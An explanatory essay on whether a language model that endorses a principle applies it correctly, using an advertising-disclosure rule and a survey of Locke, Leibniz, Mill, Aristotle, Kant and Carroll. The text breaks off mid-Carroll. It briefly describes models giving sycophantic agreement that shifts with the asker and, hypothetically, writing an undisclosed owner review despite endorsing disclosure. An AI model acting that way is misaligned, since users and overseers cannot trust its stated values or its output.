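# Whether a Language Model That Endorses a General Principle Applies It Correctly in Particular Cases

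## What it means to endorse a principle and to apply it

A language model can state a general principle, explain the reason for it and agree that it is correct, and still misjudge a case that falls under it. Developers, examiners and ordinary users ask models what principles they hold and then rely on the answers, so it matters how well those answers predict the models' judgments in particular cases. The question predates language models, since philosophers were already disputing in the seventeenth century what general truths add to knowledge of particulars.

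A *principle* is a general statement, meant to cover many cases, about what is true, how to classify things, or what ought to be done. A *case* is a particular situation, example or problem to which the principle may or may not apply. For the principle "No one should be judge in their own cause", one case is a referee who owns one of the two clubs in a match.

A *language model* is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next fragment of writing in an enormous collection of documents. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that collection included public web pages, private datasets and text that other models had generated, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Further training then shapes the program into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. The *prompt* is the text a person gives the model, and even its phrasing can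 change the answer. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

### Why people ask

It is easy to ask a model whether it endorses a principle, but nobody can test how it applies that principle in every case. A model in public use encounters far more situations than its developer could list beforehand, so developers write general principles and hope that the model will apply them to new cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, for example, describes in more than 10,000 words the values the company wants its Claude models to have. The Decoder's article *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* quotes the company's reason for preferring broad principles to specific rules, which is that models need to generalise in order to exercise judgment in novel situations.

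Anthropic also asks its models what they think of the constitution. For Mythos 5.1, staff asked the model open-ended questions about what it most and least endorsed, gave it tools to edit the text, and used a language model to grade its answers for overall endorsement. Anthropic wants the model to "both act on and endorse" the contents, but concedes that it primarily measures stated endorsement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Mythos 5 contains a similar concession. It also describes two measures that would be unnecessary if endorsement reliably led to matching conduct: separate tests of whether the model adheres to the constitution, and an audit score for "coherence between actions and views", meaning how well the model's description of itself matches its behaviour.

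A high score on the bar exam, which law graduates take before they may practise, counts as evidence that a candidate can handle problems that weren't on the exam. Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out in *Machine understanding* that a person's score plausibly reflects relevant experience and abilities as well as knowledge of the content. A language model can do well on the same exam with no legal experience, and perhaps without the ability to generalise that the exam tests in people. Because assumptions that hold for human candidates may fail for a machine, Chen and colleagues advise spelling out how the evidence supports the claim.

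Users infer mostly out of habit that a model that endorses a principle can apply it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen remarks that in human cognition, expressing a thought implies understanding it. Listeners assume that someone who says "It's raining" knows about weather and has felt rain. They make the same assumption about fluent machines. An editor who wants a model to check product reviews for hidden interests will probably ask it about the disclosure rules first, get a good answer, and then give it the reviews.

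### What counts as endorsing

Here, a model *endorses* a principle, such as "anyone who recommends a product must disclose a financial interest in it", if it states the principle as correct or agrees with it when asked. Endorsement in this sense implies nothing about inner conviction, and some endorsements are much stronger than others.

A model recites the rule when it reproduces the wording, which it can do from memory. It explains the rule when it can rephrase it and say why it exists, which is that readers need to know about the interest to decide how much the praise is worth. Explaining the rule is only slightly better evidence than reciting it, because the explanation is also on the public web. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, gives much the same reason on a question-and-answer page.

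Agreement with a principle is weaker evidence of endorsement than it seems, because models tend towards sycophancy, giving answers that flatter the user or fit the user's stated preferences. A model that agrees with the rule when a consumer advocate asks, but agrees that such rules are pointless red tape when an advertiser asks, has hardly endorsed either view. It therefore helps to ask again in different words, in a new conversation, and from another apparent point of view.

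The blogger thezvi writes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Claude had seemed to treat one theory of rational choice as obviously correct. Readers replied that Claude calls the matter open in other contexts, and thezvi accepted that the original context, which included the blogger's identity and stored memories, had not been neutral enough. Although Claude's stated view varied with context, thezvi reports that it consistently gets particular problems right where that theory succeeds and its older rivals fail.

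Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5 described some provisions of the constitution, such as those on honesty, as things it already does, and accepted others, such as the priority on safety, because of the arguments for them. Only the first kind of endorsement includes a prediction about the model's behavior, which a tester can check.

Endorsing a principle, however firmly, is making a statement about the principle, not about a particular case. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements, and the other computes it from Newtonian physics as *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula ignores air resistance. On one test, the table gets 83% of the answers right and the formula 76%. For a time missing from the table, only the formula gives a prediction,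 and printing Newton's laws at the top of the table would not change that.

### Four steps from principle to conduct

"Applies it correctly" runs together four achievements:

- *Grasp* is knowing which things the terms of the principle cover.
- *Recognition* is noticing, without being told, that a case falls under the principle.
- The *verdict* is the right conclusion about the case, including where principles conflict.
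- *Conduct* is doing, writing or advising what the verdict requires.

The word "understands" obscures the separate steps between endorsing a principle and applying it. Chen and colleagues observe that people might be reluctant to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if that person commonly misapplies it, even if research showed that the person's brain encoded the matching information. On an account that equates understanding with what is inside the head, the person understands the law but is bad at using it. Much of this disagreement is about the word, and it becomes uninteresting once one asks which step failed.

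A model can fail to apply the disclosure rule at any of these steps. Suppose a user writes that a blogger owns a tenth of a headphone company and recommends its headphones, quotes the rule, and asks whether the blogger must tell readers about the stake. This is a *cued case*: the user has named the principle, so the model doesn't have to recognize that it is relevant. The model still has to grasp the rule and make a one-line deduction. If it takes "financial interest" to mean payment for the review, it will answer that an unpaid blogger owes readers nothing, even after endorsing the rule. Real disclosure rules use broad terms. In its guides for advertisers, the FTC (2025) uses the term "material connection" for the relationship between the recommender and the seller. That can include free products, even ones unrelated to the product under review, and the possibility of winning a prize or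 appearing on television.

In a case that isn't labeled as a disclosure question, a reviewer sends the model a draft review of some headphones and asks whether it is ready to publish. The reviewer's long message covers nine years of reviewing audio gear, three weeks with these headphones, a creaking hinge, a few thousand dollars of shares in the manufacturer, and an editor who wants 800 words. The draft doesn't mention the shares, and nobody mentions the disclosure rule. A model that answered the blogger question perfectly may reply with advice on commas, because it understands the rule but hasn't noticed that it applies here. Another model may notice the shares but wrongly conclude, for instance, that they don't matter because the praise is sincere, when the rule applies to the financial interest whether or not the reviewer is sincere.

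A model can also err by applying the principle too widely. In one of the FTC's examples, a physician praises an anti-snoring product in a television advertisement. The advertisement need not disclose that the company paid the physician a reasonable fee, because viewers expect that, but it should disclose that the physician owns part of the company, which they do not expect. A film star who praises the taste of a food in a commercial need not disclose even a million-dollar payment, because viewers ordinarily expect one. The one-sentence rule has no exception for expected payments, but its purpose is to help the audience weigh the praise, and telling them what they already assume does not do that. A model that followed only the rule's wording would require the film star to disclose the payment, although the FTC's standard does not.

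The model's conduct matters when it writes the post itself. The owner of the headphone company might ask it for three paragraphs of praise to post on a shopping site's review page under a first name only. In a separate conversation, the model may say that such a post should reveal the ownership. It may still write the paragraphs without a disclosure, because the owner asked for praise and developers train models to be helpful. The rule binds the owner, who has the interest, and not the model. But the post is exactly what the rule is meant to prevent, and a model that acted on its verdict would add the disclosure or tell the owner that the post needs one.

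US law goes further than the one-sentence rule. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for businesses suspected of breaking the federal rule on consumer reviews, reprints that rule in full. The federal rule bars owners from reviewing their own business without a clear disclosure and bars businesses from creating reviews by people who do not exist. If the owner had wanted a review in the voice of an invented happy customer, no disclosure would have made it legal.

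In the last case the reviewer owns nothing, but the reviewer's sister owns the shop that sells the headphones. This counts as a financial interest if the phrase covers the finances of close family as well as the reviewer's own. A model can understand the rule's terms as well as any competent speaker and see that the rule might apply, yet still be unable to tell from the wording whether it does.

The purpose of the rule favours disclosure, since readers would probably weigh the praise differently if they knew. The FTC's guides also support disclosure, since a material connection can be "a business, family, or personal relationship", though some connections are too slight to count. The consumer-review rule is more exact. It defines an immediate relative as a spouse, parent, child or sibling, which includes a sister but not a cousin. But the relevant provision puts the duty on the owner who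 solicits the review, so it does not apply if the sister never asked for one. A sensible adviser would tell the reviewer to mention the sister anyway, since that takes one sentence and is harmless on either reading. But the original rule's wording does not settle whether the reviewer *must* do so, so a tester needs some other basis for marking a model's answer right or wrong.

People who write rules seem to expect that stating a general principle won't be enough for others to apply it correctly. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) follows a single paragraph on material connections with fourteen worked examples. According to the guides, the agency addresses narrower questions, such as the wording and placement of a disclosure on a particular platform, in informal staff guidance, which it updates more often. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*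 (2026) describes a way of training models that starts from examples. Because general principles in ordinary language are vague, developers would give the model decided cases as fixed points, and the model would work out the underlying principles and extend them to new cases. Guidance and examples must also be applied, which starts a regress that philosophers have long worried about.

### The inference, premise by premise

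The editor who questioned a model about disclosure and then handed over the reviews was relying on an argument. The argument starts from the observation that the model endorses the principle, even when the question is reworded, and adds four premises.

1. **Grasp.** A model that endorses the principle knows which things its terms cover.
2. **Recognition.** A model that knows this will notice, without a cue, when a case falls under the principle.
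3. **Verdict.** A model that notices will draw the right conclusion about the case.
4. **Conduct.** A model that draws the right conclusion will write, advise or act accordingly.

The conclusion is that in cases under the principle, the model will do what the principle requires.

If every premise held without exception, the conclusion would follow. Nobody believes that, of models or of people, and the argument weakens quickly once "will" becomes "usually will". Write *E* for the endorsement and *G*, *R*, *V* and *C* for success at grasp, recognition, verdict and conduct in a given case. The probability that all four succeed is

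*P*(*G*, *R*, *V*, *C* | *E*) = *P*(*G* | *E*) × *P*(*R* | *E*, *G*) × *P*(*V* | *E*, *G*, *R*) × *P*(*C* | *E*, *G*, *R*, *V*).

The bar means "given". Each factor is the chance of one success given the endorsement and the successes before it, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. If each factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.66. The score on a benchmark made of questions like the one about the blogger would be nearer 0.81, because the user has already done the recognising and the model only has to comment on someone else's behaviour. Tests that ask a model to define a concept and then use it mostly bear on the premise about grasp, and a good result on them does not support the other three premises.

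The verdict premise also requires that there be a right conclusion. There is one in the case of the blogger who owns a tenth of the company, but there may be only better and worse reasons in the case of the sister's shop. A model that gives a confident yes or no in the second case has arguably done worse than one that sets out both readings.

A model can also behave well for another reason, so 0.66 is a lower bound on good conduct. For example, it might add a disclosure to every recommendation it writes, purely out of habit. It would then disclose correctly in every review by a shareholder or owner. A tester would find the habit only by including reviewers who have nothing to disclose.

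## Locke, Leibniz and Mill on whether maxims add to knowledge of particulars

The expectation that someone who holds a principle will judge cases correctly fits an old view of knowledge, in which people reason from general truths to particular ones. Teachers in the medieval universities, and many of their successors, held that all reasoning starts from things already known and granted. They ranked a few *maxims* highest, general propositions so obvious that anyone who understands them accepts them. Typical examples are "what is, is", "it is impossible for the same thing to be and not to be" and "the whole is equal to all its parts".

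The English philosopher John Locke attacked this view in 1689, in the chapter *Of Maxims* of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (online edition, 2004). Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, defended maxims about fifteen years later. In 1843 John Stuart Mill asked a similar question about general truths people draw from experience.

"Maxims come first" can mean that people learn maxims before particular truths. It can also mean that maxims *justify* particular truths, so that a full defence of "one and two make three" would have to appeal to a maxim. Or it can mean that maxims *guide* people, so that having a maxim in mind helps them judge new cases. These claims are independent. A linguist can justify a sentence by a rule of grammar that its speaker never learned, and a proverb can bring a useful thought to mind without proving anything. Only the claim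 about guidance bears directly on whether a person who endorses a principle will apply it correctly, but most of the arguments are about the order of learning and about justification.

### Locke's case against maxims

Locke first asks what makes a maxim self-evident. He holds that to know something is to perceive that two ideas agree or disagree. The knowledge is self-evident when a person perceives this at once, just by comparing the two ideas. In other cases, such as a long geometrical proof, the person needs intermediate ideas to see the agreement.

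But countless propositions that nobody calls maxims are also self-evident. Anyone with the idea of a circle sees that a circle is a circle as clearly as that whatever is, is. Mathematicians list it as an axiom that equals taken from equals leave equals. Locke answers that if you take two fingers from the five on each hand, it is at least as clear that equal numbers remain. He finds few self-evident truths about which qualities must go together, and none about the existence of anything besides oneself and God, but maxims don't help in those areas either.

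Locke then argues that people learn particular truths before general maxims. A child knows that a stranger is not its mother long before it knows that the same thing cannot both be and not be. People can compare only the ideas they have, and their first ideas are of particular things. General ideas take effort to form. The general idea of a triangle, for example, must be neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once".

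From these two points Locke concludes that people do not derive the rest of their knowledge from maxims. Many people know that one and two make three without having thought about wholes and parts. Learning that the whole is equal to all its parts makes them no surer of the sum. If anything, the ideas of whole and part are harder to get clear than those of one, two and three. If a defender of maxims replies that "one and two make three" is itself a principle, then there are innumerable principles, and the defender can no longer hold that knowledge rests on a select few.

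Locke sharpened the argument in a passage he wrote for a later edition, which Andreas Blank (2018) discusses in *Cartesian Logic and Locke's Critique of Maxims*. Suppose a child is to learn from "the whole is bigger than a part" that its little finger is smaller than its body. The child must first see that the finger is a part and the body a whole. But a child who could doubt that the finger is smaller could just as reasonably doubt that it is a part. The child therefore needs the knowledge that the maxim was supposed to supply before it can apply the maxim. Blank's general point is that people can apply a maxim to a situation only if they can apply its terms to that situation. This is the step of grasp, and stating the maxim does not give people that ability.

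Locke also denies that maxims help anyone discover anything. Newton had recently proved many new truths by finding intermediate ideas that connected the ones he was interested in, not by contemplating "what is, is". Locke thinks maxims have only two uses. Teachers use them to set out a science that others have already discovered, so that pupils have ready-made rules to apply. Debaters use them to silence opponents. The universities awarded victory to whoever had the last word, and a skilled debater could always produce another argument or distinction, so debates needed some propositions that nobody could deny without disgrace. Because every argument stopped at these propositions, Locke suggests, people mistakenly thought that knowledge began with them.

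### How a certain truth supports opposite conclusions

Locke argues that maxims can be harmful as well as unnecessary, because a person can be completely certain of a maxim while having a poor idea of the thing it is applied to. His main example is the vacuum, a space with nothing in it.

Descartes had identified body with extension, the property of taking up room in three dimensions. A follower of Descartes can therefore reason as follows.

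1. What is, is, so any idea is the idea that it is.
2. "Body" stands for the idea of extension.
3. "Space" also stands for the idea of extension.
4. So space is body, just as surely as body is body, and there cannot be a space without body in it.

Someone else, who uses "body" for things that are extended and also solid, meaning that they resist other things entering their place, can reason just as confidently to the opposite conclusion.

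1. It is impossible for the same thing to be and not to be, so two distinct ideas are not one idea.
2. "Body" stands for the idea of extension together with solidity.
3. "Space" stands for the idea of extension alone.
4. So space is not body, and there can be a space without body in it.

Locke uses two maxims here, but he thinks they amount to little more than the claim that the same is the same and not different. Both disputants accept both maxims and disagree only about what "body" stands for, so becoming more certain that "what is, is" would not help anyone decide which of them is right. Locke says people have to use their senses to find out what bodies exist.

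The maxim does make disputants more confident. Someone with a faulty idea of body now thinks that anyone who disagrees is denying that a thing is itself. Locke complains that people notice the words have stayed the same and assume the subject has too.

Locke thinks the danger is greatest with complicated ideas such as those of man, gold and virtue. A child in England who has made white skin part of the idea of man can "demonstrate" that a Black person is not a man. Someone who makes laughter and rational speech part of the idea can demonstrate that infants are not men, and he says he has talked with very rational people who believed this. Someone who leaves out bodily shape, and keeps only a body with language and reason, can demonstrate that a man might have four feet and no hands. The child may never have heard of the maxim, and learning it would not correct the mistake but would supply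 an argument for it.

Locke says he does not want to reject maxims, since they are true. He concludes that people with clear and steady ideas hardly need them, and that people with loose ideas use them to entrench their errors.

Locke's warning requires only that someone can accept a true maxim, reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion because of a faulty idea, so the objection that nobody argues from maxims doesn't defeat it. Jonathan Bennett, who edited a modernised version of Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (2004), finds it implausible that people in these disputes would use maxims to work out their conclusions. He seems right about the psychology, since a follower of Descartes who rejected the vacuum would talk about the nature of matter and never mention "what is, is".

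Leibniz has a different objection, that Locke blames the wrong thing. Combining any truth with a falsehood can lead to false conclusions, so the example involves a misuse of ideas, not of maxims. Leibniz is right that the maxim is not at fault, but this doesn't help the person Locke wanted to warn, who was relying on the maxim to avoid mistakes.

Leibniz also points out that we can't always deny one idea of another just because the two differ. Having three sides is a different idea from having three angles, yet every three-sided figure has three angles. Likewise, even if the ideas of space and body differ, it takes a further argument to show that there can be a vacuum, or space without body. So the second disputant's certainty that the ideas differ proves even less than Locke implies.

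The German philosopher Johannes Clauberg, a follower of Descartes, identified the difficulty of applying maxims before Locke did. Blank quotes him as writing in 1654 that a maxim about causes may be beyond doubt while people still dispute whether this thing is the cause of that one. A debater who can settle the dispute by examining the thing itself doesn't need the maxim, and one who can't gains nothing from it unless the opponent happens to concede the point.

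Blank's own criticism is the most damaging to Locke's wider conclusion. Locke moves from "maxims do not increase knowledge" to "maxims are useful only for teaching and for ending disputes", which follows only if they have no other use. The sixteenth-century French logician Petrus Ramus had already described one. According to Ramus, people who formulate maxims make explicit the rules they already follow when they reason well. Cicero argued that if vice has great power to make a life miserable, then virtue must have great power to make it happy. He was following the rule that contraries have contrary consequences, presumably without thinking about it. Someone who writes the rule down learns nothing new about virtue but gains a standard for checking other arguments of the same form.

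Ramus agreed that maxims do not help anyone identify causes or avoid bad definitions, so this does not affect the vacuum example. Locke's point about the order of learning still holds too. But Locke has not ruled out that people who correctly judge that blue is not red already rely on a general principle they have never put into words.

### Leibniz on unstated premises

Leibniz believed this, and he answered Locke chapter by chapter in *New Essays on Human Understanding* (English version, 2005), a dialogue between a spokesman for Locke and a spokesman for himself. He concedes immediately that people become aware of particular truths first. But he argues that the order in which people discover truths varies from person to person, while the order of reasons is always the same, and in that order particular truths rest on general ones. The child who recognises its mother before hearing of any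 maxim is therefore not evidence against him.

Leibniz's model is the *enthymeme*, an argument with a premise left out. Someone who says "Socrates is human, so he will die" leaves out "all humans die" and may not even have thought of it. But if they have to defend the inference, they will find that it depended partly on that premise. Leibniz thinks people rely on maxims in the same way when they judge that green is not red. He compares maxims to muscles and tendons, which people need for walking even when they are not thinking about them. As evidence, he says that everyone, educated or not, gets upset when a liar contradicts himself about something that matters to them. They are using the principle of contradiction, although many of them could not state it.

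A second argument is that no number of observed instances can show that something *must* be so. The Greeks and Romans always saw day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to conclude that this happens everywhere, since it does not happen near the North Pole. Leibniz calls people who rely on past regularities without looking for the reasons "empirics", and he thinks other animals are all like this, which is why people can trap them so easily. Someone who knows the reason for a regularity can work out where to expect exceptions. This is a good point about guidance as well as justification, but it concerns people who know why a rule holds, and someone can be certain of a rule without knowing why it holds.

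His third argument is that demonstration needs maxims. Locke had asked what principle anyone could need to prove that two and two are four. Leibniz supplies a proof. He defines 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1, and 4 as 3 + 1, and he assumes the axiom that one may substitute equals for equals. Then

2 + 2 = 2 + 1 + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4.

The proof has a small gap, which the German logician Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1884. The first step gives 2 + (1 + 1) and the next needs (2 + 1) + 1, but neither the definitions nor the axiom allows the regrouping. The gap gives some support to Leibniz, because everyone had been relying on a general principle without noticing, and some to Locke, because people were certain that two and two are four before anyone supplied the missing step.

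Leibniz also corrects one of Locke's maxims. "The whole is equal to all its parts" holds only if the parts do not overlap. For example, 7 and 8 are both parts of 12, but together they make 15. Someone who had only memorised the maxim could go wrong here. The problem is easiest to see from the example, which fits Locke's view that knowledge begins with particulars.

Where Leibniz clearly has the better of the argument is on general methods. Suppose you want two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose difference is 6. A little calculation gives 8 and 2. If you write *x* for the sum and *y* for the difference, the same calculation gives

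larger number = ½(*x* + *y*), smaller number = ½(*x* − *y*),

and you never have to solve that sort of problem again. In the same spirit, Leibniz says that if Pythagoras had noticed only that a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 satisfies 9 + 16 = 25, he would have been only half a discoverer. Long proofs also depend on earlier theorems, because a mathematician who went back to definitions every time would get hopelessly lost.

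To some extent the two philosophers are talking about different things. Locke mostly attacks maxims that are close to tautologies, such as "what is, is", so it is not surprising that nobody learns much from them. Leibniz also counts theorems and laws of nature as maxims, including the principle that nature acts by the shortest or most determinate way, which he thought could explain almost all of optics. A person who knows the formula for finding two numbers from their sum and difference can solve cases that nobody has tried. But that person still has to see that a problem about two people's ages is a problem about a sum and a difference, and the formula doesn't mention ages.

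Leibniz discusses noticing when he defends propositions that Locke had dismissed as trifling. In his example, a man in danger needs a bullet and has a mould but no lead. A friend says, "Remember that the silver you have in your purse is fusible", meaning that it melts. The man already knew that but had not thought of using it. Leibniz believes that many moral sayings work in this way, by making people think at the right time of what they already know. In the terms introduced earlier, the friend helps with recognition. But the example also shows that the man's general knowledge did him no good until somebody else connected it with his situation.

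The main difficulty for Leibniz is the comparison with unstated premises. An anatomist can show that the tendons were there while the person was walking. An unstated premise is identified only when someone defends the inference, and the defender may be constructing a justification afterwards rather than reporting how the judgment was made. The argument therefore supports the claim that the particular judgment has a general justification, but gives much weaker support to Leibniz's further claim that the person's thinking relied on the principle. Even if it did, just as learning the names of the tendons does not make someone walk better, stating the principle need not improve the person's judgment.

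Locke would add that a person who cannot see that white is not black will not see it with the help of a maxim, since the maxim is no more evident than the thing in doubt. Leibniz more or less agrees about such simple truths, conceding that nobody needs to mention a maxim to reach them. But he still gives general truths a role in justifying necessary truths and in organising long chains of reasoning. He thinks the right balance between principles and particular cases depends on the subject. In his view, lawyers could manage with a thousandth of their books, because they can trace most decisions back to principles, while physicians would not have too many recorded observations if they had a thousand times as many.

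### Mill on the general proposition as a record

Mill asks about principles that people learn from experience, and he approaches the question through the *syllogism*, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. In his example, the premises are that all men are mortal and that the Duke of Wellington is a man, and the conclusion is that the Duke will die. The Duke was still alive when Mill wrote, so nobody could check the conclusion by observation.

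Critics had long charged that such arguments beg the question, that is, assume what they are supposed to prove. They argued that you are entitled to say that *all* men are mortal only if you are already satisfied that every man is, including the Duke, so any doubt about the Duke should also be a doubt about the premise. The logician Richard Whately had replied that the premise contains the conclusion only by implication, and that reasoning brings it out. Mill objected that if this meant you had asserted the Duke's mortality without realising it, you ought to have realised it, and that the reply still did not explain what entitled you to the premise.

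Mill accepts the charge against the syllogism as an account of how people get new knowledge, and argues that the inference happens earlier. The evidence that the Duke will die is that John, Thomas and everyone else born long enough ago has died. If those deaths are good enough evidence for "all men are mortal", they are good enough evidence for the Duke's mortality directly, and the general proposition adds nothing to the proof. Mill concludes that all inference is from particulars to particulars. The general proposition is a record of inferences already made and a short formula for making more. Someone who "deduces" that the Duke will die is like someone who looks up a fact in a notebook, which may be indispensable but is not where its owner first learned the fact.

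Mill thinks people reason directly from case to case all the time. A child who has burnt a finger avoids the next candle without ever having thought that fire burns, and a burnt dog does the same. A village matron prescribes for a neighbour's child what she remembers working for her own. A Scottish manufacturer once hired an English dyer to teach the other workmen how to make his fine colours. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful, and when the manufacturer asked him to convert the handfuls into weights so that others could learn the method, he couldn't.

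In the best-known story, Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, advised a man of practical good sense who had become governor of a colony and had to preside over its court without legal training or judicial experience. Mansfield told him to give his decisions boldly, because they would probably be right, but never to give his reasons, because they would almost certainly be wrong. Mill argues that past experience guided the governor's decisions and that any principle he offered would be an afterthought, so it would be absurd to think that the bad reason had produced the good decision.

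The dyer and the governor judge cases well but cannot state the principle, so the ability to state a principle is not necessary for good judgment. Showing that someone can state a principle and still judge badly takes a different example, and Mill gives one from geometry. Students who know a theorem have trouble applying it when the diagram looks very different from the one in the original proof, and usually only long practice with many diagrams fixes this. Mill takes this as evidence that they were reasoning from figure to figure. It would be explained equally well if they were reasoning from the theorem but failed to recognise that it covered the new figure. On either explanation, knowing the theorem was not enough for them to apply it correctly.

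Mill still thought general propositions were useful. He says Mansfield would have much preferred a judge with the same experience who also had sound general principles. Stating the principle exposes bad inferences. Under the emperor Marcus Aurelius, a Roman might have expected the next emperor, Commodus, to rule justly, since the last few had. If he had asked whether the same evidence showed that *all* Roman emperors are just, he would have thought of Nero and Domitian and become more careful about Commodus. General propositions also help because nobody can remember all the cases. Mill says most people are helpless without them as soon as a case is at all complicated. The drawback is that people forget the original cases and go on trusting a maxim that rested on poor evidence.

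The strongest objection to Mill starts from his own account, on which we infer that Socrates will probably die because he resembles people who have died. Socrates also resembles them in countless ways that have nothing to do with mortality, so the reasoner has to pick the resemblance that matters. If that resemblance is being human, the same evidence supports the same conclusion about every human. Mill accepts this, saying that whenever people may infer one new case they may infer an indefinite number. But then the justification for the inference is general even if the reasoner only ever thought about Socrates, which is close to what Leibniz had said about unstated premises.

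Mill's claim about where the evidence comes from still stands. For a truth learned from observation, the general statement has no support beyond the cases behind it and whatever entitles people to extend them. Someone who learned the maxim from a book has only the record, without the experience of making the observations, and Mill stresses that one must still read the record correctly. He also seems to have shown that people can judge skilfully without the principle. But he has not shown that necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, rest on instances in the same way, so Leibniz's argument about necessity still needs an answer.

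Mill makes an exception for general propositions that people accept on authority, and laws are his clearest example. A legislator's command does not record past observations, so the general statement comes first and people work out the particulars from it. They have to decide whether the legislator intended the command to cover the present case, and Mill calls this interpretation, not inference. The rule that a reviewer must disclose a financial interest is a principle of this kind. To apply it to a shop owned by the reviewer's sister, someone must work out what the people who made the rule meant by "financial interest" before they can write the second premise of the syllogism.

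## Why knowing a rule does not settle how to apply it

Someone who knows both premises of a syllogism may still fail to draw the conclusion. In *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle describes a man who knows that every mule is sterile and that a certain animal is a mule, yet thinks that it is pregnant. The man has never considered the two facts together, and Aristotle says that until he does, he does not know that this animal is sterile.

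Aristotle explains the mistake by distinguishing three senses of "know". A person can know the universal, here that all mules are sterile. He can also have the knowledge proper to the particular case, and he can exercise that knowledge, here by thinking of the animal as a mule and therefore as sterile. The man has the knowledge but isn't exercising it. Aristotle adds that the man's mistake does not contradict his knowledge of the universal, because he has not reasoned his way to the opposite view. Being wrong about one mule is therefore poor evidence that he never believed all mules are sterile.

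Aristotle also thought that someone who knows a universal already knows, in a sense, the particulars under it. A person who knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles knows this, in that sense, even about a triangle they have never come across. Elvidge (2023), in *How Does Aristotle Understand the Paradox of the Meno?*, reports that scholars agree in calling this potential knowledge, but doubts that it is natural to call it knowledge. Calling it knowledge would imply that, if there are 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, someone who knows that all atoms are made of protons implicitly knows 10<sup>80</sup> things.

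Another scholar, Benjamin Morison, defends Aristotle with the example of Angela, a girl who knows that cookies are off limits to her but hasn't heard about the batch that has just come out of her parents' oven. Morison finds it natural to say that Angela knows she shouldn't eat *these* cookies. Elvidge replies that people who say this are expressing an expectation that she will know it when she sees them. The remark sounds odd when it is about cookies she will never encounter. Elvidge seems to be right, and people who say that someone knows how a rule applies to cases they haven't met are likewise making a prediction.

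In his discussion of practical wisdom in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book VI, chapter 7), Aristotle says that someone who knows that light meat is digestible and healthy, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy. Someone who knows that chicken is healthy is more likely to succeed. The first person fails to grasp the rule because they do not know what "light" covers.

In Book VII, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how people can act against what they know to be best. One of his answers is that they may not recognize that a principle applies. A person may know that dry food is good for everyone and that food of a certain sort is dry, but not know, or not have in mind, that the food on the table is of that sort. Another answer is that appetite or anger can put people in a state like drunkenness, in which they have knowledge but cannot use it. They may still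 say the right things, just as drunks can recite proofs and verses of Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a subject before they understand it. Aristotle gives their words about as much weight as an actor's lines.

### The regress argument

More instruction is the obvious remedy. The man with the mule could learn to check an animal's species before calling it pregnant, and the person choosing meat could learn a list of light meats. Often this works. But it cannot be the whole remedy, for a reason that several philosophers have put as a regress argument:

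1. Applying a rule to a case takes a judgement that the case falls under the rule.
2. Suppose that every such judgement consists in applying a further rule, which sorts the cases that fall under the first rule from those that don't.
3. By the first premise, applying the further rule takes a judgement that the case falls under *that* rule, and by the supposition this judgement consists in applying a third rule.
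4. The series never ends, so nobody could finish applying any rule.
5. But people do apply rules.

The supposition must therefore be false. At least some judgements that a case falls under a rule do not consist in applying another rule.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, uses the everyday example of an instruction manual. To follow one, a person needs to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If applying instructions always required further instructions on how to apply them, nobody could tighten the first screw. People must therefore be able to use at least some skills without guidance.

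Here, "applying a rule" means using a statement of the rule as a guide. The argument allows that unguided judgements can be explained, and that someone can describe them by a rule afterwards. For example, a coin-sorting machine separates coins by size because they drop through holes of different widths. An engineer can write down the rule that the machine conforms to, but the machine does not use that written rule to sort the coins.

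In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant separates understanding, the ability to have rules, from judgement, the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. Kant argues that logic cannot supply rules for judgement, because people would need judgement to apply those rules too. He concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A physician, a judge or a ruler may know many excellent rules of medicine, law or politics, and may even teach them expertly, but still stumble in applying them.

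Kant gives two reasons why a physician who knows the rules may still stumble in applying them. The physician may lack the natural ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule, or may not have had enough practice with examples. Kant calls examples the "go-cart of judgment", after the frame in which infants learned to walk. He thinks they sharpen judgement but usually make people's understanding of the rule less precise, because an example rarely fits the rule exactly and people who lean on examples get used to treating the rule as a formula.

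Kant concludes more from the regress than it supports. If a rule always needs judgement to apply it, then rules alone cannot teach judgement. It doesn't follow that people are born with or without it, and Kant himself allows in his second explanation that practice can supply what was missing. He would need a different argument for his opinion that a lack of judgement is stupidity, for which there is no remedy.

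Kant also tries to describe how people apply ordinary concepts. No image could capture the concept of a triangle, because the concept covers all triangles and an image must show a particular kind, such as a right-angled one. The concept "dog", he suggests, signifies a rule by which the imagination can sketch a four-footed animal in general. If a person had to consult this rule like a manual, the regress would start again, so the imagination must simply carry it out. Kant admits that he can't explain how it does so, and calls it an art hidden in the depths of the soul.

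### Premises that never produce a conclusion

Kant's argument is about seeing that a case falls under a rule. A similar regress threatens the next step, in which a person who has seen this draws the conclusion. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), presents it as a comic dialogue about two steps and a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
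- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

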